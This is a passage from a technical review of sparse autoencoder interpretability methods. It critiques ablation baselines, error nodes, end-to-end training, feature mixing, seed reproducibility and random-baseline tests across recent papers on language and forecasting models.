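The left-hand term is the divergence that ablation alone would cause. The right-hand term depends on how the latent's direction relates to the error, and it can have either sign. If splicing causes a divergence of 0.1 nats and ablation alone would cause 0.001, the right-hand term can lie between −0.02 and +0.02 nats, up to 20 times the size of the ablation effect. Calculating the KL divergence directly between the two spliced outputs avoids this problem, as does keeping the error in place.

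An error-preserving ablation can still mismeasure a feature's importance. If the SAE captures only 70% of a feature's strength, the other 30% stays in e and the test understates the feature's importance. The test can also overstate the importance of the tilted latents that Delisle and Tan found in TopK SAEs, because keeping e doesn't restore the broken cancellation.

### A forecasting study without a spliced baseline

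*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) applied the simplest design to Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter version of Amazon's forecaster that uses 4,096 bins. Mishra trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents, 64 of them active at once, and tested individual latents at three layers of the encoder, which processes the past values. The test data were measurements from electrical transformers.

The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the forecast distribution is from the value that actually occurred. Lower is better, and for a forecast that is a single number the CRPS equals the absolute error. For each latent, Mishra set its value to zero, decoded the result, put it into the model and subtracted the original CRPS from the new one:

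| Encoder layer | Latents tested | Mean increase | Median | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 5 (early) | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
| Block 11 (middle) | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
| Block 23 (final) | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
| Block 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

All 392 ablations made the forecast worse. Mishra concluded that every tested latent holds information that the model uses and can't recover from the other latents.

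The paper doesn't report a CRPS for the model with the SAE spliced in and all latents intact. As Mishra describes the method, each of the 392 increases therefore includes the increase caused by the splice itself. If that increase is larger than most latents' effects, nearly every ablation will seem harmful, even for latents that do nothing.

The larger run suggests that this is what happened at the final layer. The 200 increases are almost identical, with the largest only 3% above the mean. Either 200 different latents happen to be equally important, or nearly all of the increase comes from something they share. When Mishra removed latents cumulatively, up to all 200, the CRPS went from 3.59 to 3.58. If removing any one of them really raised the CRPS by 2.37, removing all 200 should have raised it far more.

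The starting scores of the cumulative tests also suggest this. In the smaller runs, they were 7.05 at block 5, 2.61 at block 11 and 3.62 at block 23. An untouched model would have about the same score whichever layer the analyst was about to edit, so these scores probably already include the effect of the SAE. If they do, and if both of the larger tests used the same data, the untouched model's CRPS would be about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.2, and splicing in the SAE would by itself roughly triple it.

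The claim that most of the 2.37 comes from the splice is an inference from the published method and results, and Mishra doesn't make it. In the smaller run at block 23, removing 64 latents even lowered the CRPS from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that the final layer contains features that help with other kinds of data but slightly harm forecasts on this dataset. But if the starting score includes the splice's effect, the improvement is relative to a damaged model, and 2.73 may still be much worse than the untouched model's score.

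An increase in CRPS shared by all the latents can't explain the results at the middle layer, where removing one latent raised the CRPS by 38.61 and the median increase was 1.26. Removing 64 latents there raised it from 2.61 to 25.32. Some of those latents evidently matter, although tilted latents could exaggerate the effect. The smaller runs are also noisy. They used 256 stretches of data with four sampled forecasts for each, and Mishra describes them as statistically limited. At block 23, the standard deviation between latents fell from 2.07 to 0.03 in the larger run, which had four times as many stretches and twice as many forecasts for each. Sampling noise would have fallen by a factor of only about three, so something else must differ between the runs.

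Mishra also ranks the layers and finds the middle one the most important. Each layer's mean includes the effect of splicing in that layer's SAE, so part of the ranking could reflect how well each SAE reconstructs its layer. One additional run per layer, with the SAE in place and no latent removed, would show how much.

### A study that keeps the error in place

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used the error-preserving design to study how language models represent stories. They found 695 latents in GPT-2 small, 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B that were more active on more story-like texts. They then subtracted these latents' contributions from the raw residual stream at every layer and every token except the first.

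Keeping the reconstruction error avoids the loss added by replacing the original activations with their reconstruction, but removing hundreds of latents at once might harm predictions on any text. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated each test with ten random sets of the same number of latents. The increase in prediction loss from ablating the selected latents had correlations of 0.83 to 0.86 with how story-like the text was, compared with 0.01 to 0.07 for the random sets.

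The models also wrote less story-like text after the ablation. Two other language models rated how clearly the output followed a character or other agent, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating fell by 1.86 points in Gemma and 1.53 in Llama, compared with 0.36 and 0.06 for the random sets. Some of the ablated output was broken, mostly by repetition. In Gemma, the share of broken texts rose from 2.1% to 12.7%, compared with 6.7% under random ablation. Excluding these texts changed the results by at most 0.11 points.

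The random sets have as many latents as the selected ones, but those latents may be less active. Some may hardly ever activate on the test texts, so subtracting a random set may remove a much shorter vector from the residual stream. The selected latents were also picked for being more active on stories, so subtracting them changes the activations more on stories than on other texts. That alone could make the loss rise more on stories, even if the latents' directions were unimportant. A stricter control would subtract vectors of the same length along the directions of other latents.

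### Error nodes in circuits

The verb-agreement circuit in Gemma-2-2B contained error nodes as well as latents. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already built such circuits in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, using SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model. An activation's latents and error node together reproduce it exactly, so substituting them for the activation does not change the model's output.

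To find out which nodes matter, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric was how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". They estimated how much the metric would change if a node took its value from the other sentence. In the simplest version of this estimate, g is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation, and the total effect of swapping the activation is

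g·(x′ − x) = (z₁′ − z₁)(g·d₁) + … + (zₘ′ − zₘ)(g·dₘ) + g·(e′ − e)

where the primes mark values from the other sentence. The last term is the error node's share. If the total is 2.0 and the error node contributes 0.6, then 30% of the estimated effect runs through something that the latents don't describe. (The terms can also have opposite signs, so a small total may hide a large contribution from the error.)

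Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance on verb agreement, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to reproduce half. Marks and colleagues note that this comparison is unfair to neurons when the feature circuit includes error nodes, because each error node is a whole vector. As in Gemma-2-2B, performance dropped sharply when they removed the residual-stream error nodes, and less when they removed those for the attention and MLP outputs.

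They also found that ablating a few important latents was enough to destroy the model's performance on the task, even with all the errors left in place. So the latents were necessary for the behaviour, but they weren't sufficient without the errors. An error-preserving test can establish only that latents are necessary, and a paper that reports only this kind of test shouldn't claim that its latents explain the behaviour completely.

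Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic use error nodes for a similar purpose in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They train cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. These transcoders read the residual stream at one layer and predict the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly hard, since the original model got them right but with less than 80% confidence. Errors at one layer also affect the inputs of the next, so they can compound.

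To analyse a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction error back at every layer and keep the attention patterns fixed. This guarantees that the corrected model's output matches the original model's exactly, even if the transcoder is very bad, because the error nodes are then larger. They note that the match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

A circuit explains less when much of the effect runs through error nodes. An analyst can label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, but can't label an error node this way because it mixes an unknown number of features. In Anthropic's graphs, error nodes also have no incoming connections, so the reader can't trace them back to the part of the prompt that produced them. Each node's value applies only to that prompt, so the reader can't use the graph to predict what the value would be if a number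 in the prompt changed. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, notes that error nodes are often among the most important contributors to a circuit.

Ameisen and colleagues check a graph's mechanism by changing groups of latents in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "36+59=" with 95, and the graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Doing the same for the number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The results support the separation into two paths, but not a precise account of how the model calculates each digit.

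### Training an SAE to preserve the output

Researchers can also try to reduce how much splicing in the reconstruction degrades the model's output. An ordinary SAE's training loss doesn't take that output into account, so Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) changed the loss in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They spliced the reconstruction into the model and trained the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the spliced and original outputs, plus the usual L1 penalty. They kept the language model's own weights fixed and called the result an end-to-end SAE.

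In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, end-to-end SAEs had less than 45% of the splice cost of ordinary SAEs at the same L0. Alternatively, they could reach the same splice cost with far fewer active latents. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6:

| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
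| End-to-end plus later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. Giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably close the gap.

The main objection is that two models can produce the same output by different computations. In the two-dimensional example, the original activation (1.0, 0.9) gives an output of 0.1, but so would the reconstructions (0.1, 0) and (5.1, 5.0). An SAE trained only to match the output is not penalized for producing either of these instead, so its latents may describe quantities that the original model never represented.

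Braun and colleagues found that splicing in an end-to-end SAE moved the activations at every later layer much further from the original ones than splicing in an ordinary SAE did, even though the outputs were about equally good. End-to-end SAEs trained with different random seeds also learned quite different latents. Many different sets of directions apparently produce nearly the same output, and an analyst has no good way to tell which set the model uses.

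As a remedy, they added a penalty for errors in the activations at all later layers. This version, the last in the table, still needed only about half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE. Its errors in the later layers were close to those of the ordinary SAE, and its latents were similar across seeds. The penalty makes the spliced model less likely to compute its output differently from the original model, but similar activations on ordinary text don't guarantee that the two models will respond similarly to an intervention.

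### A short fine-tune

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because the later layers have to run forwards and backwards at every step. It also can't reuse stored activations, so each additional SAE requires as much compute as the first. Karvonen estimates that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer could take up to 48 times as much compute as with ordinary training.

Karvonen therefore trained SAEs in the ordinary way and added the KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training run. The squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model and layer, so Karvonen rescaled the KL term in every batch to give both equal weight. This short fine-tune reduced the increase in the model's loss from splicing in the reconstruction by 20% to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat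 full end-to-end training with 40, 80 or 160 active latents but did worse with 20.

Much of the improvement seems to come from correcting something simple. When Karvonen restricted the update to each of the SAE's weight matrices to rank 2, allowing changes in only two independent directions, the fine-tune still achieved more than half of the gain. Other small corrections achieved around 60% of the gain, but adding them after the fine-tune brought hardly any further improvement. All of these corrections reduce the added loss from splicing in the reconstruction without enlarging the dictionary, although most of that loss remains after any of them.

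*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adapts the language model to a fixed SAE. This also makes the loss rise less when the SAE is spliced in, but the analyst is then studying a slightly different model from the one they set out to explain.

Reducing the loss added by splicing in an SAE's reconstruction didn't consistently make its latents more useful. Karvonen tested the latents with SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. Fine-tuning ReLU SAEs made single latents better at identifying known concepts, but made it harder to remove a misleading cue from a classifier by ablating latents. For TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and also mixed. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start scored lower than ordinary ones on several tests, even though they added a similar amount of loss to the fine-tuned SAEs. Karvonen points out that these tests favour neatly separated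 concepts, so an SAE could score worse and still be closer to what the model computes.

For a model that outputs real numbers, the squared change in the forecast can replace the KL divergence, as in Liu and Xie's fine-tuning of TSAE. The same objection applies more strongly there, because a single number constrains the activation less than thousands of token probabilities do.

### Replacing several layers at once

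Fully explaining a computation usually involves more than one layer. Ordinary SAEs at different layers represent much of the same information because the residual stream carries it forward. If an analyst splices in all of them, each SAE after the first also receives an input that the earlier ones have distorted.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, address both problems by predicting each selected layer from the previous one:

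later activation ≈ A × earlier activation + c

They use linear regression to fit the matrix A and offset c that predict the later layer's activation from the earlier layer's. They then train the later layer's SAE only on the difference between the actual activation and this prediction. To rebuild the later activation, they apply the same formula to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the SAE's output.

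One experiment replaced between four and seven layers of Gemma-2-9B at once, with 160 active latents per SAE. In a normal run, where each replacement affects the input to the next, ReSAEs raised the cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. This means the typical probability of the correct token fell to between 34% and 48% of its original value with ReSAEs, and to between 9% and 20% with ordinary SAEs. When every ReSAE received clean activations from the untouched model, the increase was only 0.03 to 0.06 nats. Testing SAEs on clean inputs can therefore greatly overstate how faithful they are when used together.

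The ReSAEs achieved this with worse reconstructions. In Pythia-1.4B, they explained 78.0% to 86.4% of the variance in the original activations, compared with 82.3% to 90.2% for ordinary SAEs. With clean inputs and 320 active latents, they still gave a cross-entropy of 2.398 nats, close to the original model's 2.260. Poduval and colleagues see this as evidence that ReSAEs preserve the part of the activation that matters for later computation.

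Part of ReSAEs' advantage may come from a looser limit on active latents. A ReSAE's reconstruction of the fourth selected layer also uses the latents of the three before it, so it can draw on four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE with the same setting. In Pythia, however, ordinary SAEs did better in normal runs with few active latents and were usually better for removing misleading cues from a classifier.

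These methods reduce the increase in loss from splicing, but an ablation test still needs the right baseline. If fine-tuning halves an increase of 0.1 nats, the remaining 0.05 could easily exceed the effect of a single latent. The two correct designs can also help address the objection that the spliced model may compute its output differently from the original. An analyst can make the same change to a latent in the spliced model and in the original model with the error kept in place. If the outputs and later activations change similarly, the two models probably use that latent similarly. Otherwise, a result from the spliced model may be weak evidence about the original.

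## Why a close reconstruction can still give the wrong features

Keeping the reconstruction error e in place stops it from distorting an experiment but doesn't correct a latent that points in the wrong direction. If a latent points partly along one feature and partly along another, changing the latent changes both features. A dictionary of such mixtures sometimes has a lower training loss than the correct dictionary.

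### How too few active latents mix features

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives a minimal example with two orthogonal features, f₁ and f₂, each with a strength of 1 when present. f₁ occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. The SAE has two latents, but only one may be active at a time.

- With one latent for each feature, the SAE reconstructs f₁ alone exactly. When both features are present it has to leave one out, for a squared error of 1. The average over all inputs is 0.4.
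- Now tilt the first latent towards f₂, so that it points along (0.83, 0.55). When f₁ occurs alone, the reconstruction is (0.69, 0.46), which contains some f₂ that isn't there, and the squared error is 0.31. But when both features occur, the error falls from 1 to 0.08. The average is only 0.15.

Another dictionary does even better on these data. If the first latent points along f₁ and the second along (1, 1)/√2, every input can be reconstructed exactly with one active latent. But no latent represents f₂, and the latent for f₁ is inactive whenever f₂ is present. If f₂ also occurred alone on 1% of inputs, the average error would rise from zero to only 0.005.

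Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for TopK SAEs without offsets. If the active features on some inputs exceed the SAE's limit on active latents, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Tilting one latent by a small amount ε towards a second feature lowers the error in proportion to ε on inputs where that feature is present but its own latent is inactive. On all other inputs, the tilt raises the error only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt lowers the average error.

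They then trained SAEs on artificial activations with five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs rather than the number for each input. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from the correct solution it had started from. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latent for each of those four acquired a component of it. Negative correlations produced negative components. Uncorrelated features didn't mix, although the proof implies some mixing whenever features occur together. The offsets that the proof leaves out may explain the difference.

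A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, but the squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at equal L0, so here they would reject the correct SAE. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, though many latents stayed correct. Starting with the L0 too high and lowering it to 11 during training gave the right features, while starting too low and raising it left many of them wrong.

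### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so the evidence from language models is indirect. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become more alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This average was lowest at the true L0 on the artificial data.

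In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best on a collection of over 100 probing tasks. Most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100, so they probably mix features to some extent.

The figure of 200 is rough. In one Gemma layer, the similarity was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the right one. A single L0 may not suit every latent, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others seemed to become more mixed. Some of the 200 active latents may also be approximating the dense component that Deng and colleagues found.

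### Failures with the right number of active latents

Even with L0 set correctly, an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match. When some features were far more common than others, as seems likely in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

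An SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the rare features, because the most common 8% of features in this test account for roughly 55% of the variance. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 and still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success depends on the simplified data, because its advantage disappeared in their tests on a real model.

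More data or better optimisation won't necessarily recover the right features. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows, in a simplified model, that the sparse-reconstruction objective itself can favour merging two features or splitting one, even with unlimited data.

Even an exact reconstruction with the correct directions may give the wrong latent values. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, which Fumero presented at an ICLR workshop in 2026, makes this argument and derives bounds on the resulting error. One source of error is overlap between the directions. In the earlier example with three colours in two dimensions, adding equal amounts of red, green and blue changes nothing, so red at strength 1 gives exactly the same activation as red at 2 with green and blue at 1. A sparse code with the correct three directions reports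 red as 1 in both cases and has no reconstruction error in either. If the true value was 2, the reported one is half of it. (The raw activation is identical in the two cases as well, so a probe couldn't tell them apart either.)

The workshop paper proposes a training penalty that makes the latents more self-consistent, and reports better recovery on artificial and real data. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues) concludes from theoretical work that standard SAEs generally shrink some features and lose others, except in extreme cases. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen et al., 2026) presents what it describes as the first SAE training algorithm with a recovery guarantee. A practical version, which assigns latents to groups with different target frequencies, did well on models with up to 2 billion parameters. However, any such guarantee depends on assumptions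 about how the activations arise, which an analyst can't fully check in a real model.

### Different runs learn different latents

A practical test is to train the SAE again with a different random seed. If the activations have one correct decomposition and SAEs find it, both runs should learn the same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on several models, keeping the data and its order the same between runs. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other and counted the pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

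An SAE with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of its latents between training runs. A smaller SAE on an MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE evidently misses features that another run would have found.

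The overlap was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, which fits Delisle and Tan's result on massive activations. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding latents or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. The effect of allowing more active latents is in some tension with the finding that most SAEs have too few.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the latents are correct either. When L0 is too low, the training loss pushes latents towards correlated features, so every run could have the same error.

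### Reconstruction settles first

An SAE's reconstruction loss often levels off long before its feature directions settle. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Liu measured agreement by finding each latent's closest match in the other SAE and averaging the cosine similarities.

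The final average agreement was 0.73. Liu calculated that two random dictionaries would score about 0.30 here, so the final agreement was 2.44 times the random level. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of only about 0.09, but the random score is higher because it uses the best match among many candidates. SAEs on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level after enough training. Agreement early in training can also be misleadingly high. Restarting inactive latents briefly raised it to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level without restarts.

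Another ICML 2026 paper, *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in some cases with limited training compute, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of the random baseline. The directions agreed better with more training, but agreement on when the latents activate and what they do lagged behind.

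A finding by Korznikov and colleagues may explain this. After only 5% of its training, their SAE for Gemma-2-2B explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting values. If an SAE can reconstruct well from almost any set of starting directions, training does little to push two runs with different starts toward the same ones.

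### Tests against random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much the learned directions matter by training SAEs with one component held at or near random values and comparing them with fully trained SAEs on three measures. The results shown here are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is how accurately the best single latent identifies a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latent values can change one fact about a subject, such as a city, without changing other facts about it.

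| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to random directions | 79% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random directions | 57% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random weights | 48% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Latents also remained easy to describe when the decoder was kept close to random directions. Given a short description of a latent, a language model could predict with 88% accuracy whether a passage activated it, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE.

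The fully trained SAE did better than the baselines in most of Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, so their claim that the baselines "match" it is too strong. Across designs, layers and models, it was better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The near-random decoder can also move partway toward real features. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which still allows a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. However, a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows at most 0.31, lowered the probing score only slightly, to 0.637. The baselines with a fixed decoder still have a trained encoder, so they can learn when to activate a latent but not its direction.

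The results show that decent scores on these tests are weak evidence that the features are correct. With 73,728 latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance.

Another control replaces the model's own weights with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models randomized in this way. In many settings, the latents' interpretability and the reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network still carries information about its input tokens, so latents for particular words may well be easy to describe without showing anything the model learned in training.

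### Subspaces can recur when single latents don't

SAEs from different runs can find the same information even when their features disagree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and found that a latent had, on average, a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is far more than in Llama, probably in part because the GPT-2 SAEs had only 16,384 latents. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

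Removing the stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable latents activate less often. The unstable latents mostly responded to fragments of words, punctuation and other surface details.

The directions of the unstable latents were also concentrated in a part of the space that recurred across runs. A classifier trained to recognise these directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. This is stronger evidence that the region recurs than overlap alone, because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the residual stream's, and two subspaces of that size would overlap considerably by chance.

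*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity requirement, all the best solutions for a dataset share the same subspace, and the training procedure determines which directions in that subspace become units. The paper predicts something similar for groups of SAE latents that are active together.

For a numerical output, this suggests attributing the result to the whole group. Suppose a group contributes (3, 4) to the activation, and the output is 0.1 times the sum of the coordinates. One SAE might represent this contribution with a single latent that adds 0.7 to the output, while another might use two latents that add 0.3 and 0.4. The group's total is the same in both, so it is safer to report than any single latent's share.

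*PhysSAE* (2026) found a similar contrast in networks trained to solve differential equations. Matched latents from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but when the researchers retrained the networks, a measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable. The retraining varied the network's seed and not the SAE's, so this result doesn't directly show that the measure would be stable across different SAEs of one network.

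### When a worse reconstruction gives better latents

Features can also improve when reconstruction gets worse. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B after whitening them, the variance-equalising step that Delisle and Tan also tried. With whitening, the variance explained by ReLU SAEs fell from 81.3% to 77.2%, while the accuracy of the best single latent on probing tasks rose from 75.7% to 81.2%. For TopK SAEs, variance explained fell from 83.7% to 79.4% and accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.9%.

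The ReLU SAEs also improved considerably on two tests of whether ablating latents removes one concept without affecting others, but the TopK SAEs didn't improve significantly. The TopK comparison is fairer because it holds the number of active latents fixed, whereas with ReLU the same penalty can produce a different number after whitening. Both types of SAE improved on probing, so that gain seems fairly solid.

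However, it reduced the share of the loss recovered in the ReLU SAEs from 98.0% to 95.4%, so the share not recovered more than doubled. An analyst who wants to identify a concept might accept this, but one who needs accurate predictions from the spliced model might not.

### Two separate checks before replacing raw activations

If the model's loss rises only slightly when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, the SAE has preserved the information the model uses. Its latents may still be no better as units of analysis than arbitrary directions in the raw activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests include the opposite case, an SAE with the correct directions but a poor reconstruction.

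An error-preserving ablation of the tilted latent from the two-feature example can mislead an analyst. On an input with f₁ alone, the activation is (1, 0), and subtracting the latent's contribution leaves (0.31, −0.46). If the model's output is the strength of f₂, the ablation lowers it from 0 to −0.46, although f₂ was never present. An analyst who had labelled the latent "f₁" would wrongly conclude that f₁ influences the output.

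*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) points out that SAEs with the same reconstruction error and sparsity can preserve different linearly readable signals. An analyst interested in one quantity should therefore test whether the SAE preserves it, as well as measuring how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

To check the decomposition, an analyst has to train more autoencoders: one with a second seed, several at different values of L0, and a baseline with a frozen component. The agreement between seeds should be compared with that of random dictionaries. If a latent appears in only one run, the analyst can still test its direction as a hypothesis on the raw activations, but shouldn't assume the latent is one of the model's variables.

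## When raw activations are enough

Song and colleagues have analysed one forecasting task both with and without SAEs. In an earlier version of their paper, they looked for physical quantities in SAE latents. In the current version, from 2026, they mainly use raw activations and report the SAE results in the supplementary material.

### Forecasting springs from a list of numbers

The model is Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model from Alibaba whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions. Song and colleagues simulated three masses on a line, joined by springs, and recorded their positions every 0.1 time units. The prompt describes the task and lists between 32 and 512 time steps, each as three decimals separated by vertical bars, such as 0.531, 0.123 and 0.912. Qwen3's tokeniser makes each digit a separate token.

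The model then forecasts the next 32 steps for the third mass only, with the researchers inserting the true positions of the other two at each step. Longer histories improved forecasts of both the positions and the changes between steps. The researchers measured both because a forecast that stays near the average can have a moderate position error and still miss the oscillation entirely.

They recorded the residual stream at the bar just before the third position, the last token before the model starts to write its forecast. In about every fourth layer, they correlated each of the 5,120 coordinates with the system's total, kinetic and potential energy, and with the position and velocity of the third mass. The highest correlations with energy-related quantities were fairly weak in early layers, rose towards the middle and then levelled off. They also rose gradually with the length of the history.

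### The two arguments for skipping the SAE

Song and colleagues argue that a model's prediction should ideally stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. They consider this especially hard here because a small disturbance can change a decimal number. They also suggest that the model may already represent physical quantities in fairly disentangled form, with little polysemanticity, which would leave an SAE less to separate.

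The argument from reconstruction error is stronger for some analyses than for others. Correlating latents with energy doesn't feed the reconstruction back into the model, so the error can't change the forecast. It matters there only if it contains the information about energy, which would make the correlations weaker for the latents than for the raw activations. In an intervention, the error can change the forecast unless the design preserves the error. The earlier version plots the reconstruction loss during training for SAEs at one layer, but this squared error isn't divided by the variance of the activations and doesn't show how far splicing in the reconstruction would shift the forecast. It's therefore unclear how serious the problem is in Qwen3.

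In the supplementary material, the researchers repeated the correlations using SAEs with twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, and found the same trends. In the earlier version, the correlations with energy were also strongest in the middle layers. Using an SAE therefore hardly mattered for this conclusion. But the agreement is weak confirmation, because both analyses pick the best of several thousand units by the same statistic and share its weaknesses.

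SAEs can also be useful for numerical tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B solve simple reinforcement-learning tasks from examples in its prompt. Using SAEs, they found representations that closely match temporal-difference errors, which measure how much an outcome differs from the predicted reward.

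### What a correlation with energy can show

Springs without friction conserve energy, so 32 time steps from one simulated trajectory all have the same total energy. The effective sample size for total energy is therefore closer to the number of trajectories than to the number of time steps.

This matters a lot when the analyst searches thousands of coordinates for the best one. Suppose there are 20 trajectories of 32 steps each, and 5,120 coordinates unrelated to energy or to each other. If all 640 data points were independent, the best coordinate would reach a correlation with energy of about 0.15 by chance. If the coordinates also hardly changed within a trajectory, there would be only 20 independent points, and the best would reach about 0.75.

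Song and colleagues compare the correlations for energy with those for a random quantity drawn on the same scale. Total energy is constant within each trajectory, so this baseline is fair for it only if the random quantity is constant too. They also compare successful forecasts with failed ones, which helps show whether the correlations accompany good forecasting.

Neuroscientists have long had the same problem with slow signals. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* describes how slow drift in recordings can produce apparently significant "nonsense correlations" between unrelated signals. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* deals with this by pairing each session's neural activity with behaviour from another session, in 1,000 random arrangements. For the springs, an analyst would pair each trajectory's activations with another trajectory's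 energy values, keep the time order intact and repeat the whole search for the best coordinate. The resulting baseline also accounts for the number of coordinates searched.

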